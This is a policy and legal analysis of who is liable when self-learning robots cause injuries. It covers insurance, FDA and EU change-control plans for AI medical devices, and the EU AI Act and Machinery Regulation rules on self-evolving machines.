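| Cause of the fast approach | Likely payer in the EU | Likely payer in the US | Strongest defence | Evidence that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's monthly model | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The previous model would also have hit the worker | A copy of the previous model |
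| Unattended local learning | Manufacturer, especially if the robot is connected | Manufacturer, but less certainly | The robot was safe when sold | A history of the robot's learned speeds |
| Integrator's retraining | Integrator, and the manufacturer if it authorised the work | Integrator | The fault was in a part the integrator did not change | The training data and the original model |
| Workers rewarded speed and the owner refused updates | Uncertain: manufacturer, employer or accident insurer | Possibly nobody | The refused update would have prevented the injury | Who gave the rewards, and what the update notice said |

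If the month-14 model caused the change, the manufacturer can hardly blame anyone else, because it trained the model and sent it to all 400 robots. Its best defense is to replay the sensor recording with the month-13 model and show that the robot would have hit the worker anyway. It can do that only if it kept that model.

If the robot learned on site without supervision, nobody at the warehouse or the manufacturer chose the new speed. An EU court could still hold the manufacturer responsible because it supplied the learning software. In the United States, the worker would have to argue that the robot should have had a speed cap from the start. The manufacturer would reply that it sold a safe robot and that the warehouse watched it speed up for a year without reporting the change. Even if the jury only partly agreed, some states would reduce the worker's award by the warehouse's share of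 the fault.

Now suppose an integrator recorded three weeks of traffic in the warehouse and retrained the model without the manufacturer's permission. The integrator is the obvious defendant, like Prodomax in the *Holbrook* case. It would probably argue that the manufacturer should have capped the robot at a safe speed near people, whatever model it ran. If that argument succeeded in the EU, the manufacturer could be jointly liable, which would help the worker if the integrator had little money. In the United States, the manufacturer would respond that the integrator had substantially altered the product.

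The manufacturer's position is strongest if workers rewarded the robot for speed and the owner refused an update that would have limited that speed, because recital 51 of the Council of the European Union's text protects manufacturers in that situation. The worker could answer that the danger came from the learning software, which Article 11(2) lists separately from missing updates. A court might also find that the robot should never have been able to turn a few careless rewards into a dangerous speed.

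If those arguments failed, a Dutch worker could still claim against the employer, and a German worker would still receive the usual accident insurance benefits. An American worker might receive only workers' compensation, because the law protects the warehouse from such a claim even though it was most at fault. If the injured worker had also pressed the reward button, a court could reduce any award against the manufacturer. The robot's records would not show whether the worker had pressed it if they listed each reward but not who gave it.

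### Making one party pay first

Lawmakers could spare injured people much of the argument over who is responsible by choosing one party to pay first and letting it recover the money from others later. In October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on claims against operators of AI systems (*Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020).

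In the resolution, the European Parliament (2020) distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator, which here would be the warehouse, is the one who primarily decides to use the system. The backend operator influences how the system works, for example through continuous updates, and may control more of the risk. Operators of AI systems on an official list of high-risk products would have been strictly liable and needed insurance. Frontend and backend operators would have split the cost of any harm according to how much control each had.

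For systems not on the list, courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care. Warehouse robots might well have fallen into this group, since Parliament was mainly concerned with AI systems that expose many people to risk in public spaces. A warehouse that had never measured its robots' speeds would have struggled to prove that it had taken care. Product liability law would still have applied to the manufacturer. The Commission did not adopt Parliament's plan for strict operator liability. It proposed the AI Liability Directive instead, and later withdrew it.

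Britain has put a similar idea into practice for cars. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer must compensate the people it injures. Those people do not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The legal scholar Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant development in British law on civil liability for automated vehicles.

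The Act also lets an insurer refuse to pay an insured person whose injury resulted directly from making software changes that the policy prohibited, or from failing to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe. The insurer must still pay a pedestrian injured in the same accident, but it can recover the money from the insured person to the extent the policy allows. This is better than leaving the pedestrian to find out which updates the owner refused.

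The injured person's carelessness can still reduce the payment. The court must then weigh that person's fault against the behaviour of a machine, which cannot be careless. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* solves this problem by treating the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. Courts could treat a robot's behaviour in the same way.

British motor insurance does not normally have to cover employees injured while working, but Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that this exception does not apply to automated vehicles. The Act would not help someone hurt by a robot in a private warehouse. If Parliament extended the rule to such robots, the warehouse's insurer would pay the worker and then argue with the manufacturer about the month-14 model. An insurer that handles many such claims is also better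 able than an injured worker to demand the robot's records and hire someone to interpret them.

American workers' compensation already provides part of this benefit, since it pays quickly and its insurer can often recover money from the manufacturer. A British-style rule would most help delivery drivers, visitors, people injured by household robots, and employees who want compensation for pain. It would be harder to run than motor insurance because governments do not register most robots, and robot owners may not have liability insurance.

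### What insurers offer now

Ordinary business insurance currently covers most robot accidents. The manufacturer's product liability policy covers claims that its robot was defective, the warehouse's general liability policy covers claims by visitors, and in the United States, workers' compensation covers employees. The reinsurer Munich Re also sells insurance for AI that performs worse than its developer promised, but this mainly protects businesses against financial losses.

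Learning robots are difficult to insure because their past accidents may be a poor guide to their future behaviour. In 2020 the European Parliament warned that a lack of data was making it hard for insurers to develop suitable policies, and that premiums could become disproportionately high. Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent, but with fleet learning, one bad update could make hundreds of robots dangerous on the same day. A manufacturer that updated ten robots first, and waited a week before updating the others, would be less risky to insure.

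Some insurers are also limiting what their ordinary policies cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. They seem aimed at systems that produce text and images, but many robots now use models first trained on text and images from the web. A warehouse owner should therefore ask, before a visitor is hurt, whether its insurer counts such a robot as generative AI.

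## How do medical regulators approve a device that will change?

Unlike courts and insurers, regulators who approve products before sale must decide whether a product is safe enough when its manufacturer already plans to change it. Medical regulators have worked on this problem longer than most, because companies that sell software for reading scans want to retrain it as data from more patients come in.

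The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally evaluated a device at one point in time and expected it to stay much the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

The type of application depends on how the device reached the market. Most manufacturers file a 510(k), which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, of which 1,553 had a 510(k) number. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Later changes to these devices need a PMA supplement. The De Novo route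 is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

FDA reviews commonly take months, so if the warehouse robot were a medical device, its manufacturer would have several new models ready before the FDA finished reviewing the first. Manufacturers therefore sold locked models, and the news site Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were still locked. A locked model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a scanner whose images look different from the training data. But *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes a risk with algorithms that keep learning, which could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

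### Approving changes in advance

In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper proposed that a manufacturer describe the changes it expected to make to a device when it first applied, along with the tests each change would have to pass. The FDA would review this plan, which it called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), together with the device.

The FDA began accepting plans for future modifications to devices before any law mentioned such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan of this kind.

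In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, giving the FDA explicit authority to approve or clear a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device. The manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with that plan, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can require the manufacturer to meet performance standards for each change and to notify people if the device does not work as planned. Section 515C applies to medical devices whether or not they use AI.

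The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final version stayed close to the draft, although the FDA widened its scope from machine learning to AI in general. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts for a plan. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

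### What a plan contains

In the December 2024 version, the FDA (2024) calls the three parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. In one of its hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

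The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how well the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Retrain the model to reduce false alarms" would be a reasonable start, while "improve the model using customer data" would give the FDA almost nothing to assess.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

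- how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what will prompt it to do so
- which tests the new version must pass
- how the update will reach users, and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards

For the patient monitor, the retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the software detects. If s₀ is the original model's sensitivity, s₁ is the new model's and m is the largest loss the plan allows, the manufacturer must show that

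s₁ ≥ s₀ − m

with enough test cases to make it unlikely that the result is due to chance. Suppose the original model detects 95% of emergencies and m is two percentage points. The manufacturer would then need convincing evidence that the new model detects at least 93%. A score of 93.5% on a small test would not be enough, because the true figure could easily be lower.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, a monitor that detected 95% of emergencies could lose one percentage point in each of five updates, pass every time, and end up detecting 90%. A harder statistical problem is whether a manufacturer can reuse the same test data for every update.

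If a manufacturer can't resolve a new version's test failure, it must record the result and not release that version. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. That exception is reasonable, but a company eager to release an update may be too quick to blame the equipment.

If the software controls hardware, the manufacturer must also test how the change affects the hardware. This is important for robots because a new model might do well on recorded camera images but command movements that the robot's brakes cannot stop in time.

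The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of making all of them. An assessment would have helped the warehouse manufacturer, because it should consider interactions such as a clash between an old learned speed and a new shared model before the first sale.

### Automatic changes and local changes

A plan must specify whether the software will make a change automatically or only after a person acts, for example by reviewing the new model. The FDA does not rule out automatic changes, and its guidance covers "continuous learning". But it commits only to considering plans that include them, and it recommends that manufacturers discuss these plans with the agency before applying. It also suggests limiting what automatic updates can change. For a robot, these limits would be an operating envelope.

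The plan must also specify whether all devices will receive the same change or some will change differently to suit a hospital or patient. The FDA calls these global and local changes, and they largely correspond to fleet learning and local learning. A manufacturer that proposes local changes must explain which local conditions would justify them.

In the FDA's example of a local change, software recommends settings for a ventilator. The manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. This is much more cautious than letting a robot learn on its own, because the manufacturer tests every retrained model before anyone uses it and a healthcare provider still enters the recommended settings.

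The guidance gives no example of a device that makes local changes automatically, as the warehouse robot does when it adjusts its approach speed. If such a device changed every night, its software would also have to run the acceptance tests every night, using data from that site that the model had not learned from. A small hospital might not produce enough data for a meaningful test.

Some devices already on sale adjust themselves in a limited way. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, a system that doses insulin for people with diabetes. Users start by entering their body weight, and the software then adapts its dosing to their glucose readings. This is local learning, because two people's devices come to dose differently. However, the rule for adjusting the dose stays fixed, and the FDA could review it as part of the original device.

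A regulator could treat the warehouse robot's approach speed the same way, since it is a single number and the manufacturer could test every value the robot is allowed to reach. That would not work for a robot that retrains a neural network on site, because nobody could test every network it might produce. The manufacturer would have to limit the robot's behaviour by other means or test each new version before use.

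### Changes that need a new application

A plan can cover three broad types of change: better performance from retraining, new sources of input data, and some changes to how or for whom the device works, such as use in a specific group within the patient population the FDA has already authorised. Every change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness.

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change a device's intended use, meaning its general purpose. The FDA also thinks that most changes to the indications for use, which describe the condition and patients a device is for, are too difficult to assess in advance. It makes some exceptions, such as for a change that lets people use the device with an additional component.

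| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the agreed margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Working with more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
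| Ventilator software | Better recommendations for one group of patients at certain sites | The same improvement, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The monitor and the X-ray software gained their new functions through retraining, and those functions performed well in tests. The manufacturers still need to apply again because the FDA never examined whether the tests were suitable for assessing them. A robot that unexpectedly learned a new job would raise the same problem, even if it did the job well.

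The FDA is stricter in the ventilator example. The manufacturer made a change that was in its plan, but could not use the agreed method for deciding which recommendations were correct, so it used another. The FDA would require a new application even if the substitute was just as good. Otherwise, a manufacturer could look at the data and then choose a test that its model would pass.

### Telling users about changes

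The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, tell users that the device has an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, what data it used and how well the device now works. It should not list planned changes before making them, because users might think their device already has them.

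Manufacturers should also summarise their plans in the documents the FDA publishes about each device, though they can leave out trade secrets. An injured person's lawyer could learn from the summary which tests the manufacturer had promised to run. Warehouse robots usually have no comparable public document.

The FDA is less demanding about what users can do if they dislike an update. In an appendix, it asks manufacturers whether users can read the new instructions before installing an update, whether they can refuse it, and whether there is a plan to return devices to an earlier version. These are points to consider, and a manufacturer could answer no to some of them. Regulators would have good reason to require a way to return a robot to its previous version if its movements can injure people.

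### Departing from the plan

A manufacturer does not have to make the changes in its plan, so patients may not receive an improvement that the FDA has authorised. Sonja Fulmer, an FDA official, said that a plan "isn't like a road map that you're committed to", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The manufacturer can also file a new application for a change instead of relying on the plan.

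A manufacturer that makes a planned change must follow the plan. Under American law, a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded", terms that cover products that break the FDA's rules as well as contaminated or falsely labelled ones. Shipping such a device between states is illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Whether following the plan protects a manufacturer from lawsuits is a separate question.

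A manufacturer also generally needs the FDA's permission before it loosens an acceptance test in the plan or adds a new type of modification to it. Without this rule, a company could get a strict plan approved and then weaken it.

The FDA does not see each new version before release and relies heavily on manufacturers to check their own work. Manufacturers must document every change as part of their quality system, the procedures they use to design and make devices, and FDA inspectors can examine those records. A manufacturer that later applies for some other change must summarise what it has done under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether those earlier changes were adequate.

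Congress limited how far unreviewed changes can carry over from one device to the next. A company that wants to show that its new device is equivalent to one with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed. It can use a version changed under the plan only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

### How many devices have a plan

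Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this low use a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify what was stopping manufacturers from using the plans.

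Some manufacturers may have gone without a plan because preparing one takes time and can delay the first sale. A start-up may also not know which changes it will want in two years. Other manufacturers may not need a plan because they don't intend to retrain their models or because their changes are too small to require a new application. The low figure therefore does not show that the other 751 devices would have been better with a plan.

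Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the devices with a plan and a modification protocol for 83%, but only 72% had all the elements they looked for. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, while 33% used messages on the device's screen. A nurse who has used a machine for three years is unlikely to reread its manual, so a message on the screen would probably reach more people.

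Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and its manufacturer later retrained it under that plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

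The model in Fibresolve stays locked between updates. The plan allowed the manufacturer to replace one fixed model with another after testing, so the model did not change while a doctor was using it. The monthly fleet update for the warehouse robots could work in much the same way, but the local speed adjustment could not.

### Surgical robots and the FDA's work in 2026

None of the FDA's six hypothetical examples is a robot. The closest is probably an ultrasound system that adjusts its own imaging settings during a scan, but a mistake would usually produce a poor image rather than injure the patient directly.

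Surgeons have nevertheless taken an interest in predetermined change control plans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from SAGES, an American surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated FDA reviews could delay useful improvements to surgical technology. It describes the plans as especially useful for moderate- or high-risk products.

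That argument is stronger for software that labels anatomy on a screen than for software that moves an instrument. Surgeons practise with a robot until they know how it will respond. An update could make its movements more accurate on average and still cause an injury if a surgeon expected the old response. The FDA's guidance lets manufacturers include user training in their update procedures, and for a surgical robot that training may matter as much as the test results.

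A rehabilitation robot that helps a patient walk presents a similar problem. The robot may learn to give less support as the patient gets stronger. If a global update then changes how it estimates strength, the learned level of support could be too low, and the patient could fall. The manufacturer would need to test the update with the range of settings its robots had already learned.

The FDA has started several projects in 2026 that could affect such devices, though none has replaced the PCCP guidance:

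- On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. It proposed considering both how independently a device acts and how serious a mistake would be, a framework that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports. More than 500 comments had arrived by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.
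- In late September, it published draft guidance on applications for robotically assisted surgical devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.
- It also plans to finish its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025.

The proposed framework for generative AI would suit robots well. A robot that suggests a movement to a surgeon acts less independently than one that makes the movement itself, and a mistake near an artery is more serious than one made while positioning a lamp. But the FDA has not yet turned the framework into rules, and many learning robots do not use generative AI.

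Robots also change in ways unrelated to AI, such as when the manufacturer fits a stronger motor. Section 515C allows a plan to cover these changes too, but the FDA's guidance on PCCPs for devices without AI has been in draft since August 2024, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

Japan had a law on change plans before the United States did. Since September 2020, manufacturers there have been able to ask the regulator to confirm a plan for later changes to a medical device. Once a manufacturer has done the planned work and got the expected results, it can notify the regulator of the change instead of applying for approval again. The scheme, known as IDATEN, is not limited to AI.

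In Canada, manufacturers of higher-risk devices normally have to apply for an amended licence before making a significant change. Health Canada, the national regulator, published guidance in February 2025 that lets manufacturers of machine-learning devices include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in their application. They can then make the changes the plan covers without applying for an amendment each time.

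MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out five principles that the British regulator agreed with the FDA and Health Canada. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the product's whole life. Following these principles does not by itself exempt a British manufacturer from having a change assessed.

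In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, adopted the same five principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document covers medical software in general and uses the same three parts as the FDA's guidance. It is not binding, and the forum acknowledges that some countries do not accept predetermined change control plans.

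The forum also warns that some countries may not allow local changes. A company that sells the same robot in several countries might therefore have to turn off local learning in some of them. The forum advises manufacturers to consider carefully how local and global changes affect each other, and it recommends monitoring the cumulative effect of changes.

### The EU's medical device rules

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has no general equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Notified bodies, rather than a single agency like the FDA, assess most devices that carry more than a low risk. For the highest-risk devices, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval before making a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing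 certificate.

For many other devices, the notified body mainly certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documents for a sample of its products. The manufacturer must tell the notified body if it plans substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices the system covers. A company that retrains a model may therefore have to discuss with its notified body whether the change is substantial, and two notified bodies might disagree.

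Older devices face a stricter rule. Many products that notified bodies certified under the EU's previous laws can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, but only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. Correcting a software error usually does not count as a significant change, but changing an algorithm may. The manufacturer of such a device therefore has a strong reason not to retrain its model, even if doing so would make it more accurate.

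On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, along with the separate one for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. The proposal would allow change-control plans, in which a manufacturer and its notified body could agree on certain changes in advance. The manufacturer could then make those changes without seeking approval each time. The proposal would also move medical devices into the part of the AI Act that now contains machinery. As things stand, the AI Act's rule on pre-determined changes will apply to many medical devices from August 2028.

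The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the proposal before it becomes law, and they do not appear to have adopted a final text. If they do, notified bodies will need to apply similar standards to these plans. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, so a company whose plan one body considered too vague could take its next product to another.

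## What do the EU's AI and machinery rules require of a machine that changes itself?

For high-risk AI systems that keep learning, the EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's change-control plans. A manufacturer can describe certain changes before the first sale and then make them without repeating the conformity assessment. Lawmakers originally meant this rule to cover learning robots in factories and warehouses as well as in hospitals. But in July 2026 the EU took machinery out of most of the AI Act, so industrial robots will fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and deals with learning differently.

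### Changes described before the first sale

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), imposes its strictest product rules on high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it.

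Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for pre-determined changes, which are those the manufacturer described and the assessor examined before the first sale. Without this exemption, a robot that learned every night might need a new assessment every day. The manufacturer must also record these changes in the technical documentation, together with the measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

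Recital 128 of the EU's AI Act describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That covers a robot that learns to reach a shelf faster, but not a delivery robot that learns to carry people, because carrying people is a new function and would probably change the robot's intended purpose.

Nobody can list every setting a learning robot will reach, so in practice the manufacturer has to describe limits. For example, an assessor can examine a plan that lets a robot choose any approach speed between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second. CERRE likewise concludes that learned changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since changes beyond them could create new risks.

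The definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, so it is not obvious what the exception adds. It may be meant to make the test stricter for learning systems. A provider that expected its system to change but had no written description of the changes could not rely on the exception, because nobody could check what it had expected.

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which its AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and the human oversight. For the warehouse robot, these might be, respectively, a retrained model, a new memory for users' corrections, a higher speed limit and a decision to stop measuring speeds after updates. The last change would leave the software untouched but could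 still make the robot more dangerous.

The rules are also unclear about trials of new versions. A careful manufacturer might send the month-14 model to ten robots before sending it to the other 390. CERRE points out that regulators could treat a trial inside a product already on the market as either development or deployment of a modified system. If they treated it as deployment, and the modification was substantial, the manufacturer would need a new assessment before running the trial that might reveal a problem.

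### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) adds a duty only for high-risk systems that keep learning. The manufacturer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from. It must also take suitable measures against any of these feedback loops that remain.

Suppose the warehouse robots begin to drive faster in one aisle. Workers notice and stay out of the aisle, so the robots meet fewer people there and the data makes it look safe. The next round of training treats the aisle as almost empty, and the robots speed up again.

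Lawyers may disagree about whether Article 15(4) covers this, since "biased" often means unfair to a particular group. A statistician would call the robots' data biased because it understates how many people need to use the aisle. That broader meaning makes more sense in a rule about accuracy and robustness. The manufacturer could check for the feedback loop by keeping a few robots at their original speed and comparing how many people they and the other robots meet.

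### A planned update in a hospital

A manufacturer can follow its plan exactly and still make other systems less safe. CERRE illustrates this with a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
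- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It raises alarms more readily for patients whom System A rated as high-risk, and less readily for others so that staff do not start ignoring alarms.
- System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change-control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C tested their products with System A's old scores.

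Suppose the old version of System A rated a 78-year-old woman high-risk and the new version rates her medium-risk. System C now waits longer before raising an alarm, so it is using a setting that nobody has tested on patients of her age. System C could miss her decline even though its own software has not changed and System A has become more accurate.

The AI Act does not clearly assign responsibility for the combination. CERRE considers two of its provisions particularly relevant. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its component suppliers, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. But the vendor of System A may not know how System C uses its scores. The hospital knows, because it connected the systems, but it may not know that the meaning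 of the scores has changed. System A's vendor could reduce the danger by attaching a version number to every score. System C could then alert staff when a score came from a version that System C's vendor had never tested.

The warehouse robot has the same problem within a single machine when it gets a newer shared model but keeps a speed it learned with the old one. The manufacturer has less excuse for missing this danger, because it makes both parts and can test them together.

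### Which learning machines need an outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves under the Machinery Regulation. Part A of its Annex I lists six categories for which they must use a notified body. Four are conventional products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

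A safety function is a function meant to prevent or reduce a risk to people. For example, a robot might slow down when a person comes near. If the system it uses to recognise people keeps learning, that system belongs in Part A, but a system that only learns how to stack boxes does not. When the learning system is built into a robot, the notified body has to assess only that system, and the manufacturer can usually assess the rest.

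Lawmakers explained the requirement in recital 54 of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). They thought these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data could make harm considerably more likely and more severe. If a notified body has already assessed a learning safety component, a robot manufacturer that buys it does not need a second outside assessment just for building it in.

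The manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check every unit. Examining one design works poorly when each robot learns locally, because robots of the same type soon differ. Approving the quality system seems more suitable, since the notified body can assess how the manufacturer controls what its robots learn.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover many household robots, because it generally excludes domestic appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio equipment law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation fills some of the gap for consumer products. It requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, but does not require an outside assessment.

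### Whether a locked model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers a model that the manufacturer trained once and then locked. The answer affects many products, because most deployed AI systems have fixed parameters (Intertek, 2025). Intertek, a product-testing company, nevertheless favours an interpretation that depends on a system's capabilities and not solely on when it learns. Testing companies would gain business from that interpretation, though this does not make it wrong.

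The ordinary meaning of the words favours excluding locked models, since a model that never changes does not evolve. Under recital 55, the rules on outside assessment do not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving". The drafting history also supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that ensure safety functions in general, and lawmakers replaced that wording with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour.

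Supporters of the broader interpretation can reply that recital 55 describes software that is both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A trained person detector isn't programmed in the usual sense, because its behaviour comes from data. Two of the concerns in the Council of the European Union's text, opacity and dependence on data, also apply to locked models. A detector trained without images of workers in dark raincoats may miss such a worker whether or not it is still learning.

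The case for excluding locked models seems stronger, because recitals can explain a legal text but cannot extend its scope very far. Excluding them is less troubling than it first appears, because Part B of Annex I covers devices that detect people. A manufacturer that sells such a device separately, even one with a locked model, needs a notified body unless it follows official standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. The main gap is locked detectors that robot manufacturers build into their own machines.

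Fleet learning is harder to classify. The manufacturer retrains the model each month, and the model stays fixed while the robots use it. But the robots supply the training data, and their behaviour changes with each new model, so "partially self-evolving" could describe such a fleet. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a manufacturer that retrains a safety function this way would be wise to involve a notified body.

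### What the robot must be able to do

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out the safety requirements for machines, including those that manufacturers assess themselves. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the ways the machine is intended to change, and how machines that work together affect each other. For the warehouse fleet, the assessment should therefore cover what happens when a robot that has learned to drive fast meets an oncoming robot that has not.

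The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It must also prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". The more plausible reading is that learning must not take the robot beyond the limits the manufacturer assessed and found acceptable. Read literally, the rule could prohibit almost any increase in speed near people, because a faster robot can always hurt someone.

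Even on that reading, the warehouse robot would probably not comply, because the manufacturer let it choose its own approach speed without a limit that kept the speed safe. The injured worker could then ask the court to presume a defect under the new liability directive. But the Machinery Regulation covers only units that reach the market from 20 January 2027, so a robot sold two weeks earlier would fall under the 2006 directive that the regulation replaces.

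Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". A robot that learns a shortcut through a staff canteen outside that space would break this rule even if it hit nobody. Software can enforce boundaries on a map fairly easily, but a task is harder to define. If a robot that moves boxes learns to nudge a pallet out of its way, the manufacturer may have trouble showing that pushing pallets was part of the task.

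There are two separate duties to keep records:

| Record | How long | Possible gap after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | A learned speed may not count as a safety decision |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software installed after sale | Five years after installation | A version number does not show what the robot learned on site |

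Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with Annex III. The manufacturer might cite that word to resist giving the records to an injured worker. The worker could answer that the liability directive lets courts order disclosure regardless of why a record was made. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If a learned speed counts as part of the configuration, the robot should have recorded each change to it.

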